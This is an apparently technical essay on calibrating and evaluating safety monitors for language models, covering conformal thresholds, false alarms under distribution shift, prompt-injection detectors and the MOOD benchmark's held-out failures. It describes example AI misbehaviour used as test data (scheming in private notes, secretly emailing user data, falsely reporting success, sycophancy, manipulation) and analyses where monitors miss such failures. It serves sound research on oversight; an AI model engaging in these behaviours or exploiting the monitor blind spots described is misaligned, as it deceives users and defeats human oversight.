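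A default also depends on earlier data. Isolation forest looked like a good default in Ma and colleagues' study because it was the best of the eight detectors on the 39 datasets, which they could know only from the labels. Someone who adopts it for a new dataset assumes that the new data resemble those 39. The earlier result is still useful, provided the data behind it did not include the failures in the developer's own test.

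A developer with six known failure modes has only six held-out recalls for comparing any two candidates, fewer than the number of settings in PLF. The developer can fix most settings in advance, at values that worked on unrelated data, and choose the remaining one or two by recall on the held-out modes. If changing one of these barely affects those recalls, the developer can keep its default too.

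## Setting the alarm threshold from safe data alone

Once the settings are fixed, the nested procedure sets the monitor's threshold using only safe data. This works because the false positive rate depends only on safe conversations. A developer can collect thousands of those from ordinary use, score them and count the alarms. Recall on an unforeseen failure can't be measured this way, because it depends on the scores of conversations that nobody has yet.

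The usual method is a quantile rule. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

τ = *Q*₁₋α({*s*(*x*) : *x* in *C*}),

where *s*(*x*) is the monitor's score, *C* is a calibration set of safe conversations, α is the target false positive rate, and *Q*₁₋α is the score that a share 1−α of the set does not exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) > τ. With 1,000 calibration conversations and a 1% target, τ is the 990th score in ascending order, which leaves ten above it. The monitor must not have trained on these conversations, because it will tend to score its own safe training examples too low.

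### The cost of a false alarm rate and the data needed to check it

At a million conversations a day, a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 40 people a full working day. A 0.1% rate would reduce the number of false alarms to 1,000 a day.

Suppose the developer wants to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If it were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no alarm in *n* independent safe conversations would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at *n* = 2,995. About 3,000 safe conversations without an alarm therefore support a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. With one alarm, the developer needs about 4,750 conversations. For a rate below 1%, 299 conversations without an alarm are enough. The same calculation applies when the developer sets the threshold at the highest of the *n* scores. It doesn't apply to 3,000 conversations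 from 50 users, because conversations from the same user aren't independent.

Other bounds need far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for the quantile rule. The bound adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)) to the target rate, where *m* is the number of calibration points and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 3,000 points and δ = 5%, this adds 2.5 percentage points, making the bound too loose for a 1% target.

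### Conformal calibration

On average, the plain quantile rule produces a false alarm rate slightly above the target. With 100 calibration conversations and a 1% target, the threshold is the 99th-lowest score, and a new safe conversation has a 2 in 101 chance of exceeding it, or about 2%. With 1,000 calibration conversations, the chance is 1.1%.

Conformal calibration corrects for this. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used it on language models that screen emails for phishing and spam. They compare a new input *x* with *n* legitimate calibration examples, whose scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and compute

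*p*(*x*) = (1 + the number of *s*ᵢ ≥ *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when *p*(*x*) ≤ α. The method guarantees that a safe input triggers an alarm with probability at most α, no matter how the scores are distributed or how poor the monitor is.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new safe input must be equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. With 999 calibration examples and a 1% target, the monitor raises an alarm when the new score is among the ten highest of 1,000, which happens 1% of the time. With fewer than 99 examples, *p*(*x*) is always above 1%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 calibration examples.

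The 1% false positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. With 999 examples, about one developer in 20 will get a threshold whose actual false positive rate is above 1.6%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) argues that the average gives a company relying on a single expensive dataset very little information. The paper constructs stricter *p*-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though they sometimes catch fewer outliers.

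Coarse scores also make it hard to set a threshold, especially for language-model judges. In Bista and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 distinct scores across all the emails, and GPT-4o gave 10 (both are now old models). A threshold chosen on validation data for a 1% false positive rate gave Claude a rate of 4.0% on test emails. With 1,705 legitimate validation emails, that gap is too large to be chance, and it probably arose because many emails shared the score at the cut-off. Conformal calibration lowered the rate to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the only cut-off that met the target had a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 56.4%. The next one down would have flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o at a nonzero temperature produced finer scores and a recall of 73.2%.

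### When ordinary use changes

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, monitor a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a run with unaltered images. They call it "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee", since exchangeability can break either because successive steps of one robot episode depend on each other or because the conditions of use differ from those of the calibration run.

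Their best probe was active on only 2.63% of the steps in the calibration run, yet it started an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 tasks with unaltered images in the main experiment. The count comes from the run that set the threshold, so it doesn't show how the probe performs under changed conditions. It does show that developers must calibrate in the unit that reviewers will see. If a monitor scores each turn of a conversation separately, with a 1% false positive rate per turn and independent errors, it will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of safe 20-turn conversations. Calibrating on the highest score in each conversation avoids this.

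How far the false positive rate can rise depends on how much the traffic changes. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the rise by the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is ε, the rate can rise from α to at most α + ε. Suppose 5% of a service's traffic becomes Swahili, and the monitor flags 98.4% of it, as one combination did with safe Swahili conversations in MOOD. A 1% false positive rate would then become 5.9%, almost the full rise that the bound allows. The bound is of little use in advance, because the developer would have to know ε.

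Four studies from 2026 set thresholds on one kind of safe data and measured false positives on another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's internal signals, including MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity monitors for AI agents. Bista and colleagues applied thresholds set on one email collection to another. Biswas set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors on 399 safe prompts, so only about four prompts scored above each threshold.

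| Study and monitor | Intended rate | Safe data for the threshold | New safe data | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK on four models | 5% | Curated instructions | Real users' prompts | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, replies of two models | 0 alarms in 192 | One set of templates and formats | New templates and formats | 7.8% and 35.9% |
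| Bista and colleagues, BERT | 1% | Enron emails | SpamAssassin emails | 2.1% |
| Biswas, ProtectAI | 1% | Direct prompts | Harmless prompts with attack vocabulary | 46.0% |
| Biswas, Prompt-Guard-2, larger and smaller | 1% | Direct prompts | Harmless prompts with attack vocabulary | 19.2% and 13.0% |

The 2.1% is the worst result among the transfers between email collections. Others stayed below 1%, so a threshold doesn't always fail when the source changes. But chance can't explain the larger failures. Seeing no alarms in 192 conversations supports a rate below about 1.5%, and the rates on new templates were 5 and 23 times that. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated their curated threshold on only 200 prompts, but thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave a lower false positive rate.

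Part of the problem was that the curated prompts came from Dolly, a collection that also supplied some of MTK's reference prompts. The detector gave new Dolly prompts low scores, so the threshold was too low for prompts from other sources. Calibration data should therefore come from sources not used in training, preferably from real use. When MTK's threshold was set on real users' prompts, its false positive rate on other such prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On one model, Llama-2, average recall over twelve families of jailbreaks also fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of the earlier recall had depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary users' prompts.

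A developer can often notice a change in ordinary use without labeling any conversations. When failures are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of conversations flagged is close to the false positive rate. If a threshold set for 1% starts to flag 6% of traffic, reviewers can read a sample of the alarms to find out why. Recalibrating on recent traffic brings the rate back down, but that traffic may contain unnoticed failures. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that unnoticed outliers in the calibration set tend to make the test raise too few alarms. If ten of 1,000 conversations assumed to be safe are actually failures with the ten highest scores, the 1% threshold will equal the highest score of a safe conversation. The false positive rate will look excellent, but the monitor will miss any failure that scores below the threshold.

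### Is there one threshold for every dataset?

Biswas took the idea of a single frozen threshold from Goehausen and Sousa (2026), who tested their own company's detector on 16 public benchmarks in *Gate AI*. Among thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 1%, they chose the one with the best F1 score (which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real) and applied it to every benchmark. On the pooled data, recall was 95.4% and the false positive rate was 1.0%, but the false positive rate was certain to meet the limit because they had chosen the threshold on the same held-out predictions. The false positive rates on individual benchmarks are more informative. The detector flagged 2.7% of harmless prompts containing attack vocabulary, while Biswas measured false positive rates of 13% to 46% on prompts of this kind. The comparison favours Goehausen and Sousa's detector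 because it had trained on other prompts from each benchmark.

Goehausen and Sousa also propose a direct check on transfer. For each source, they find the threshold that would give the target false positive rate on that source alone, then measure how widely these thresholds spread around the common one. This needs only safe data, so a developer can do it before seeing any failures. A wide spread means the common threshold will be too strict for some kinds of conversation and too lenient for others.

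The best threshold can vary greatly between datasets that were left out of training. In an appendix, Fomin found that the threshold with the highest F1 score was 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset and 0.73 for Jayavibhav when each was held out. BIPIA is 95% malicious, which favours a low threshold regardless of the scores, but Deepset has the same best threshold and is only 37% malicious. Keeping the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one on Jayavibhav. A developer could find these thresholds only with labelled attacks from the new dataset.

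False positive rates in Fomin's tests varied nearly as much. At the default threshold, probes trained without the source being tested flagged 0.4% of the safe prompts in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in Enron. A service that received equal numbers of each would have a false positive rate of 8.9%, and nearly all the false alarms would affect people writing emails. The rate for each kind of safe conversation is therefore worth reporting alongside the overall rate.

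### AUROC and comparisons at equal false positive rates

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show that a threshold has stopped working. If we halve every score in the earlier example of nine invented conversations, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.80. But the highest score is now 0.45, so at the old threshold of 0.65 recall drops from 2 in 4 to zero.

A language-model judge in Biswas's study had a similar problem. On documents with hidden instructions that override the user's task, its AUROC was 0.909, but at the frozen threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of safe documents, a tenth of the intended rate, so the threshold was too strict for this data. Biswas blames the threshold alone but doesn't report the judge's recall at a corrected threshold, so weaknesses in the judge may also have contributed.

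Even when the false positive rate is right, a high AUROC can hide poor recall, as it did for probes on held-out datasets. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, but a recall of only 11.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4%. Most of these attacks scored just below the threshold, and a threshold allowing 7.6% false positives would have caught all of them. On Llama-3, AUROC for the same family was 0.918 and recall was 0.2%. With a target false positive rate of 1%, no internal detector had an average recall above 41.6% over the twelve families, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

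Correcting the threshold can also reveal that a monitor never worked on the new data. At its frozen threshold, ProtectAI missed 69.3% of the task-overriding attacks and flagged 39.7% of safe documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to allow 1% false positives on those documents, ProtectAI missed 99.3% of the attacks. Its AUROC on this data was 0.424, worse than chance, so moving the threshold could not make it useful.

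Two monitors are comparable only at the same false positive rate. The table gives recall for PromptGuard 2, an off-the-shelf detector, and for Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B. It shows the probe's recall at its default threshold and at a threshold that matches PromptGuard 2's false positive rate.

| Kind of attack | PromptGuard 2, 0.4% false positives | Probe, 6.8% false positives | Probe, 0.4% false positives |
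|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

The probe leads on three of the four kinds of attack at the default threshold, but only on direct requests at equal false positive rates. On indirect injections at matched rates, it leads LlamaGuard and a language-model judge but not PromptGuard 2, so the lead that Fomin's summary reports for activation probes holds only against the first two. The order also depends on which rate the comparison uses. At LlamaGuard's false positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. The developer should therefore choose the rate first, based on how many alarms reviewers can handle, and then compare the candidates at that rate.

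Two monitors that each flag 1% of their own vendor's safe test prompts may have very different false positive rates on the developer's traffic. The developer should reset both thresholds on the same set of safe conversations, then measure both false positive rates on a second set. Goehausen and Sousa point out that choosing a matched threshold on the same data used for scoring makes the result look slightly better than it is.

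### Recall is still unknown

A monitor that ignores the conversation and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time has a false positive rate of 1%, and its recall is also 1% on every failure mode. It would still meet the conformal calibration guarantee, which covers only safe inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that whether the method catches outliers depends on the score it is given.

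Guaranteeing recall requires examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates robot monitors for both false positives and early detection, and sets no threshold when the data can't support both targets. On unseen tasks, this method met its targets in far more runs than two conformal methods met theirs. But its detection target is calibrated on recorded failures, which don't exist for an unforeseen failure mode.

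Monitors with the same false positive rate can have almost any recall. Tehabsim and colleagues repeatedly redrew MTK's reference prompts for a third model, Mistral, keeping the test prompts fixed and resetting the threshold each time for a 5% false positive rate. Recall on one family of jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which reference prompts were drawn. A developer with only safe conversations could have confirmed each version's false positive rate, but could not have told which versions would catch the attack.

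## Keeping a known failure out of training to imitate an unforeseen one

Measuring recall requires examples of failures, so a developer can use a known failure mode as a stand-in for an unforeseen one, provided the monitor has never trained on the known one. That condition is hard to ensure with an off-the-shelf guard model. The vendor chose the training data, which are usually vast and often undisclosed, so the developer can't tell whether they include the stand-in.

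Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or company business. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Its accuracy also fell on harmful prompts alone, which made up nearly all of the new set. It caught at most 36% of the harmful new prompts, compared with at least 85% of the harmful public ones, even assuming it classified all 500 harmless public prompts correctly.

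Young suspects that the model had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, because professional framing hides their purpose. Nobody without access to the training data can say how much each explanation contributes.

In MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by using a narrow training set that leaves out seven failure modes. Researchers already know all seven, but the guard model has had no labelled examples of them.

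### The restricted training set and its audit

The prompts in the guard models' training data come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. The harm in the unsafe conversations from this source is fairly overt. In one, a user asks in which countries people are less intelligent, and the assistant names some. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained language models, three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. For in-distribution tests, they used other safe and unsafe conversations from the same source.

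To check that the training data lacked the seven failures, the researchers described each failure and had a language model judge which conversations matched the description. For each failure, the table gives the share of matching conversations in the guard models' training data and in the test set for that failure.

| Failure mode | Example of what the assistant does | Matches in training data | Matches in test set |
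|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a coded request for help with sabotaging an airliner's navigation | 2.9% | 98.0% |
| False reports and missing tools | Announces a new playlist after the function returned an error | 1.4% | 99.2% |
| Hidden function calls | Emails the user's data to someone while checking a prime number | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Insecure code | Writes a database command that an attacker can take over | 0.6% | 99.6% |
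| Scheming | Plans in private notes to steer an angry driver into danger | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Lavishly praises a user who wants to skip a check on spark plugs | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Controlling the user | Encourages a shopper to lie and make a scene to return an item | 7.8% | 92.8% |

Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. But the examples of such mistakes in their appendix all come from the test sets, so a reader can't check this explanation for the 7.8% of training conversations that matched "controlling the user". The guard model has its highest recall on that failure. If some of those matches are real, part of that recall is ordinary in-distribution performance.

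Several of the descriptions are also narrow because they specify the format of the conversation as well as the harm. A conversation counts as a false report only if it opens with a system message, and as scheming only if private reasoning comes before the reply. A training conversation with the same kind of deception in another format would not match. The audit therefore shows only that few training conversations are built like the test conversations, not that the underlying misbehaviour is absent.

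Some of the conversations in the test sets aren't failures. In the sycophancy set, for example, one user asks for a parmesan puff recipe and gets an answer with no flattery. The audit suggests that such cases are rare in most of the sets, so they have little effect on recall. Feng and colleagues also found that the test conversations overlap heavily with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor could not easily find the failures by length alone.

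### Weighting the outlier score

Many of Feng and colleagues' monitors add an outlier score to the guard model's score:

*S*(*x*) = *S*_guard(*x*) + λ · *S*_outlier(*x*).

Feng and colleagues set the weight λ to the largest value that doesn't lower recall on in-distribution unsafe conversations, with the threshold set so that 1% of in-distribution safe conversations trigger an alarm. They don't pick the λ that works best on the seven test sets, because that would mean tuning on the test data. To combine perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, they put the two scores on a common scale and average them.

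This rule needs no examples of the held-out failures. It gives the outlier score as much influence as possible without worsening performance on familiar data. But the familiar data contain few unusual harmless conversations, so the rule doesn't limit false alarms on those.

The rule also guarantees that a combined monitor's reported in-distribution recall won't be lower than the guard model's, because Feng and colleagues choose λ on the same test conversations they use to measure that recall. The reported recall is therefore not independent evidence that the combined monitor matches the guard model in-distribution.

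### Recall on the seven held-out failures

The table compares the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B with the same guard model plus both outlier detectors, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test set | Guard model | Combined monitor | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | +0.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | +23.7 |
| False reports and missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | +0.1 |
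| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | +0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | +14.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | +10.0 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | +7.0 |
| Average of all eight sets | 38.8% | 45.7% | +6.9 |
| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3% | 39.2% | +7.9 |

The paper's headline averages are 38.8% without outlier detection and 45.7% with it, but these include the in-distribution unsafe set. The averages over only the seven held-out sets, 31.3% and 39.2%, are a better measure of performance on failures outside the training data. Both are about seven points lower than the headline averages, and the gain from outlier detection is slightly larger, at 7.9 points instead of 6.9.

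Nearly all of that gain comes from failures that the guard model already caught in part. Jailbreaks alone account for 43% of it. On the three failures that the guard model almost entirely missed (false reports, hidden calls and insecure code), average recall rose only from 1.1% to 1.2%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance without perplexity did better on these three, averaging 4.3%, but its average over all seven was lower, at 38.1%. A developer who worries most about failures that the guard model would miss completely might prefer this option, but would still miss more than nine in ten of them.

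Feng and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance helps most on the failures that look least like the training data in the guard model's activations. With Qwen2.5-32B, this is true of the relative increase in recall, but the detector caught far more additional conversations for jailbreaks than for insecure code. Recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks and from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code, which is an infinite relative increase.

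The benefit also depends on the threshold. Averaged over all eight sets, the combined monitor led the guard model by 1.8 points at a false positive rate of 0.5%. At 2%, it led by 6.1 points, but the Mahalanobis distance alone led the guard model by 12.2. At 1%, the figures in the appendix with these results differ slightly from the main results (44.8% instead of 45.7% for the combined monitor), so small differences between the combinations mean little.

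Feng and colleagues tried a simpler method. They trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping that the scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. The scores were very similar, and average recall on the held-out sets was 29.5%, slightly below that of a single guard model.

### False alarms on unusual but harmless inputs

An outlier detector is meant to flag unfamiliar conversations, and most unfamiliar conversations are harmless. Feng and colleagues measured the resulting false positives on safe conversations translated into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. They kept the thresholds that gave 1% false positives on in-distribution safe conversations.

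| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall, seven held-out sets | False positives on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + uncertainty rating by a language model | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both outlier detectors | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The monitor combined with the Mahalanobis distance flagged a larger share of harmless Swahili conversations than of any held-out failure. This combination had the best recall, but it would be unusable as it stands for a service with many Swahili speakers. The uncertainty rating, a language model's estimate of how sure it is that a conversation is acceptable, adds less recall but raises almost no extra alarms.

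Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal for the Mahalanobis detector. False positives fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average recall over all eight sets stayed at 44.8%. They argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

The repair is easy, but a developer can make it only after the problem has appeared. A developer who has added Swahili still doesn't know how many false alarms the next unfamiliar language, file format or hobby will cause, and the 98.4% rate before the repair is a better guide to that than the 7.6% rate after it. Even the repaired rate is more than seven times the intended one. MOOD also has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so a developer can't use it to check whether the repair made the detector accept harmful Swahili conversations as normal.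 For the same reason, the guard model's 0.0% rate doesn't show that it can recognize harmful Swahili conversations, since a model that understood no Swahili and gave every Swahili conversation a low score would also raise no false alarms.

Outlier detectors can score much better when the test leaves out unusual harmless inputs. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a guard entirely from outlier detection, which learns only from safe text and flags prompts whose position among their nearest neighbours is unusual. One version had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. But the safe examples in each test came from the same collection as the training data, rather than from harmless prompts in the same style and language as the harmful ones. A detector would therefore do well on these tests even if it flagged nearly every prompt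 in an unfamiliar language, including harmless ones in Swahili.

When Ganguly and colleagues took both the safe and the harmful examples from HH-RLHF, the detector's AUROC was about 0.5, or chance. They note that the safe replies in this dataset contain plenty of profanity and are often almost identical to the harmful ones, so the test is unusually hard. They also trained the detector on 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous, and tested it on 1,500 others. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it had to flag 22% to 25% of the harmless ones. As with Swahili, the developer had to know about the unusual kind of harmless prompt in advance.

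The method's results may also be hard to reproduce in ordinary use because two of its four measurements compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test batch. A version without those two had false positive rates of about 20% to 35% at 95% recall, compared with about 1% to 2% for the full method. A harmful prompt in a benchmark has many similar prompts around it, but in real traffic, where failures are rare, most of its neighbours would be harmless.

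Language also affects guard models and judges, though less dramatically. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found high false positive rates on languages with little training data. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran a more controlled test on 19 monitors that check an AI agent's actions. They translated the user's request but kept the agent's action and everything else the same, so any change in the verdict came from the translation or from random variation.

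The largest rise in false positives was 5.0 percentage points, for a 30-billion-parameter model on requests in Amharic. The rises were smaller on Swahili, and some monitors' false positives fell. Only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall, the largest being 7.4 points on Amharic. Frontier models barely changed, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on Swahili and Amharic. It also gave identical verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger hid the user's request from it, so its stability shows that it judged these actions without using the request, not that it understands requests in Swahili.

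MOOD's test is harsher because it translates the whole conversation. Still, the contrast suggests that a false positive rate near 100% is a risk specific to outlier scores, and that a developer who adds such a score needs to test it on unusual harmless inputs.

### Does training on more kinds of failure help?

A production guard model trains on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's narrow set contains, and enough variety might help it recognize new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven held-out sets to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

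They first added one set at a time. Some of the improvements came from pairs of similar failures, such as the two involving function calls. To separate this from a general benefit of variety, they compared two results for each failure:

- The "union" takes the six guard models that each trained on one other failure, and counts a conversation as caught if any of the six flags it.
- The "all-but-one" result comes from a single guard model that trained on all six other failures together.

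Both can benefit from a similar failure in the training data, but only the second can benefit from seeing all six at once.

| Failure held out (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False reports and missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
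| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

All-but-one training does clearly better than the union on scheming and hidden calls, and about the same or worse on the rest. The 1.9% on insecure code supports Feng and colleagues' conclusion that variety helps with some failures but not reliably, and that developers shouldn't depend on it alone.

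However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to all-but-one training. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold, set for 1% false positives, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations if their false alarms never coincided. The single model achieves its recall while flagging only 1%. At equal false positive rates, all-but-one training would probably compare better.

The all-but-one column is also the kind of leave-one-mode-out estimate that a developer with seven known failures would want. By this measure, adding six failures to the training data helped more than adding outlier detectors did, and this was true for all six language models:

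| Language model | Guard model alone | With both outlier detectors | Trained on the six other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

These are averages over the seven held-out failures. Part of the advantage comes from the similarity between the two function-calling failures. Without those two, the Gemma 2 9B averages are 54.3% with the outlier detectors and 58.3% with more varied training, and the remaining lead comes mostly from scheming. A developer could also combine the two approaches by adding an outlier detector to a guard model trained on varied data, though Feng and colleagues don't report that combination.

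Training on more kinds of failure can also make a guard model worse at catching one it hasn't seen. With Qwen2.5 32B, a guard model trained on hidden calls caught 27.6% of false reports, but one trained on all six other failures caught only 7.3%.

The table also bears on the paper's claim about scale. The smallest Qwen model with outlier detectors averaged 29.9%, while the largest without them averaged 28.5% despite having about 20 times as many parameters. But for Gemma 2 27B, the two outlier detectors added only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings, which were the same for all sizes, didn't suit this model. Its in-distribution recall was 92.6% both with and without the detectors, which suggests that the rule for λ may have given the outlier score very little weight.

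### Did the held-out failures influence the monitor?

Feng and colleagues kept the seven failures out of the training data and the choice of λ, but used them to choose a version of the Mahalanobis detector. The detector can read activations from either the original pretrained model or the fine-tuned guard model, and it can combine them across the conversation by taking the mean, the maximum or only the last token. They compared all six versions on the held-out sets and used the best one in the main results, which is a form of oracle selection.

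| Activations from | Combined by | In-distribution recall | Average recall, seven held-out sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Mean | 90.9% | 32.0% |
| Pretrained model | Maximum | 91.1% | 32.7% |
| Pretrained model | Last token | 90.8% | 32.1% |
| Guard model | Mean | 90.8% | 31.9% |
| Guard model | Maximum | 90.8% | 33.4% |
| Guard model | Last token | 91.3% | 38.1% |

A developer with no examples of the held-out failures could have chosen by in-distribution recall, and would have picked the same version. But that version leads the runner-up by only 0.2 points, or about two conversations in 784, so the runner-up could easily have scored higher on a slightly different sample. The runner-up's recall on the held-out sets is 32.7%, so choosing it would have reduced the gain over the guard model alone from 6.8 points to 1.3.

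A nested hold-out gives a firmer answer. For each of the seven failures, it selects the version with the best average recall on the other six, then records that version's recall on the failure left out. It selects the guard model's last-token activations every time, because they have the highest recall on each of the seven failures separately. The nested estimate is therefore 38.1%, the same as the published result. Among the nine monitors in the main comparison, the same procedure selects the monitor with both outlier detectors all seven times, so the 39.2% result is also unchanged.

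So the selection broke the rule against using test failures, but these two choices don't appear to have inflated the published recalls. A developer with several known failures to hold out would have chosen the same monitor, though one with only in-distribution data would have needed some luck to choose it. Neither check covers decisions that the paper doesn't compare, such as which kinds of outlier detector to try or which layer to read.

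Feng and colleagues attribute the winner's success to how they trained the guard model. The model makes its decision from the last token, so training should concentrate safety information there. This is plausible, and a developer could have used it as a reason to choose that version in advance, but the paper presents it as an explanation of the results rather than a prediction.

Future results will need more care because later developers can use MOOD's public dataset and leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to choose their designs.

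### How new were these failures to the language model?

The pretraining data for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 must have included flattery, manipulation and insecure code, and probably some published jailbreaks. The seven failures may therefore have been absent only from the last stage of training.

Feng and colleagues define novelty relative to the data they used to train the monitors, and they audit only those data. They also start from pretrained models without the developers' later safety training, which removes one obvious source of labelled failures. These steps avoid a problem with off-the-shelf guard models, whose safety training may have included the failures in the test. However, the underlying language model may still have encountered something similar.

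The results on insecure code suggest that such encounters matter less than one might expect. In MOOD's example, the assistant inserts text from a web address directly into a database command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. This well-known security flaw is explained all over the web, so the language models had almost certainly read about it. Yet all six guard models, which had been fine-tuned to flag a different kind of unsafe conversation, had a recall of 0.0% on insecure code.

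For other failures, pretraining may have helped a lot. A guard model trained on openly harmful answers can catch manipulative advice more easily if the underlying language model already represents both as bad for the user. Larger models generally had higher recall, which is consistent with this explanation but could also reflect a general improvement in ability. Comparing two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text covered a failure would measure the effect, but MOOD has no such pair. The recalls on sycophancy and controlling the user may therefore overestimate recall on failures that are also missing from pretraining data.

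When Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's activations for Qwen2.5-32B, conversations from the training distribution lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe, and the sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line. This raises a related doubt, because it could mean that the two failures aren't very new. Feng and colleagues reply that a model can have similar activations for different things if the difference didn't matter in training.

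If that reply is right, it also limits the detector, because a distance computed from the activations can't recover a distinction the activations have lost. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) makes the general argument. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that happens to have the features separating cats from dogs. In MOOD, the pretrained model's activations did worse than the guard model's last token, although going back to them would seem to be the remedy. On the three hardest failures, none of the six versions reached 10%.

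### From a narrow monitor to a production monitor

MOOD's numbers come from monitors that nobody would deploy. A production guard model has more varied training data, and the all-but-one results suggest that its recall on a new failure would usually be higher than 31.3%, though not that it would be high on every new failure.

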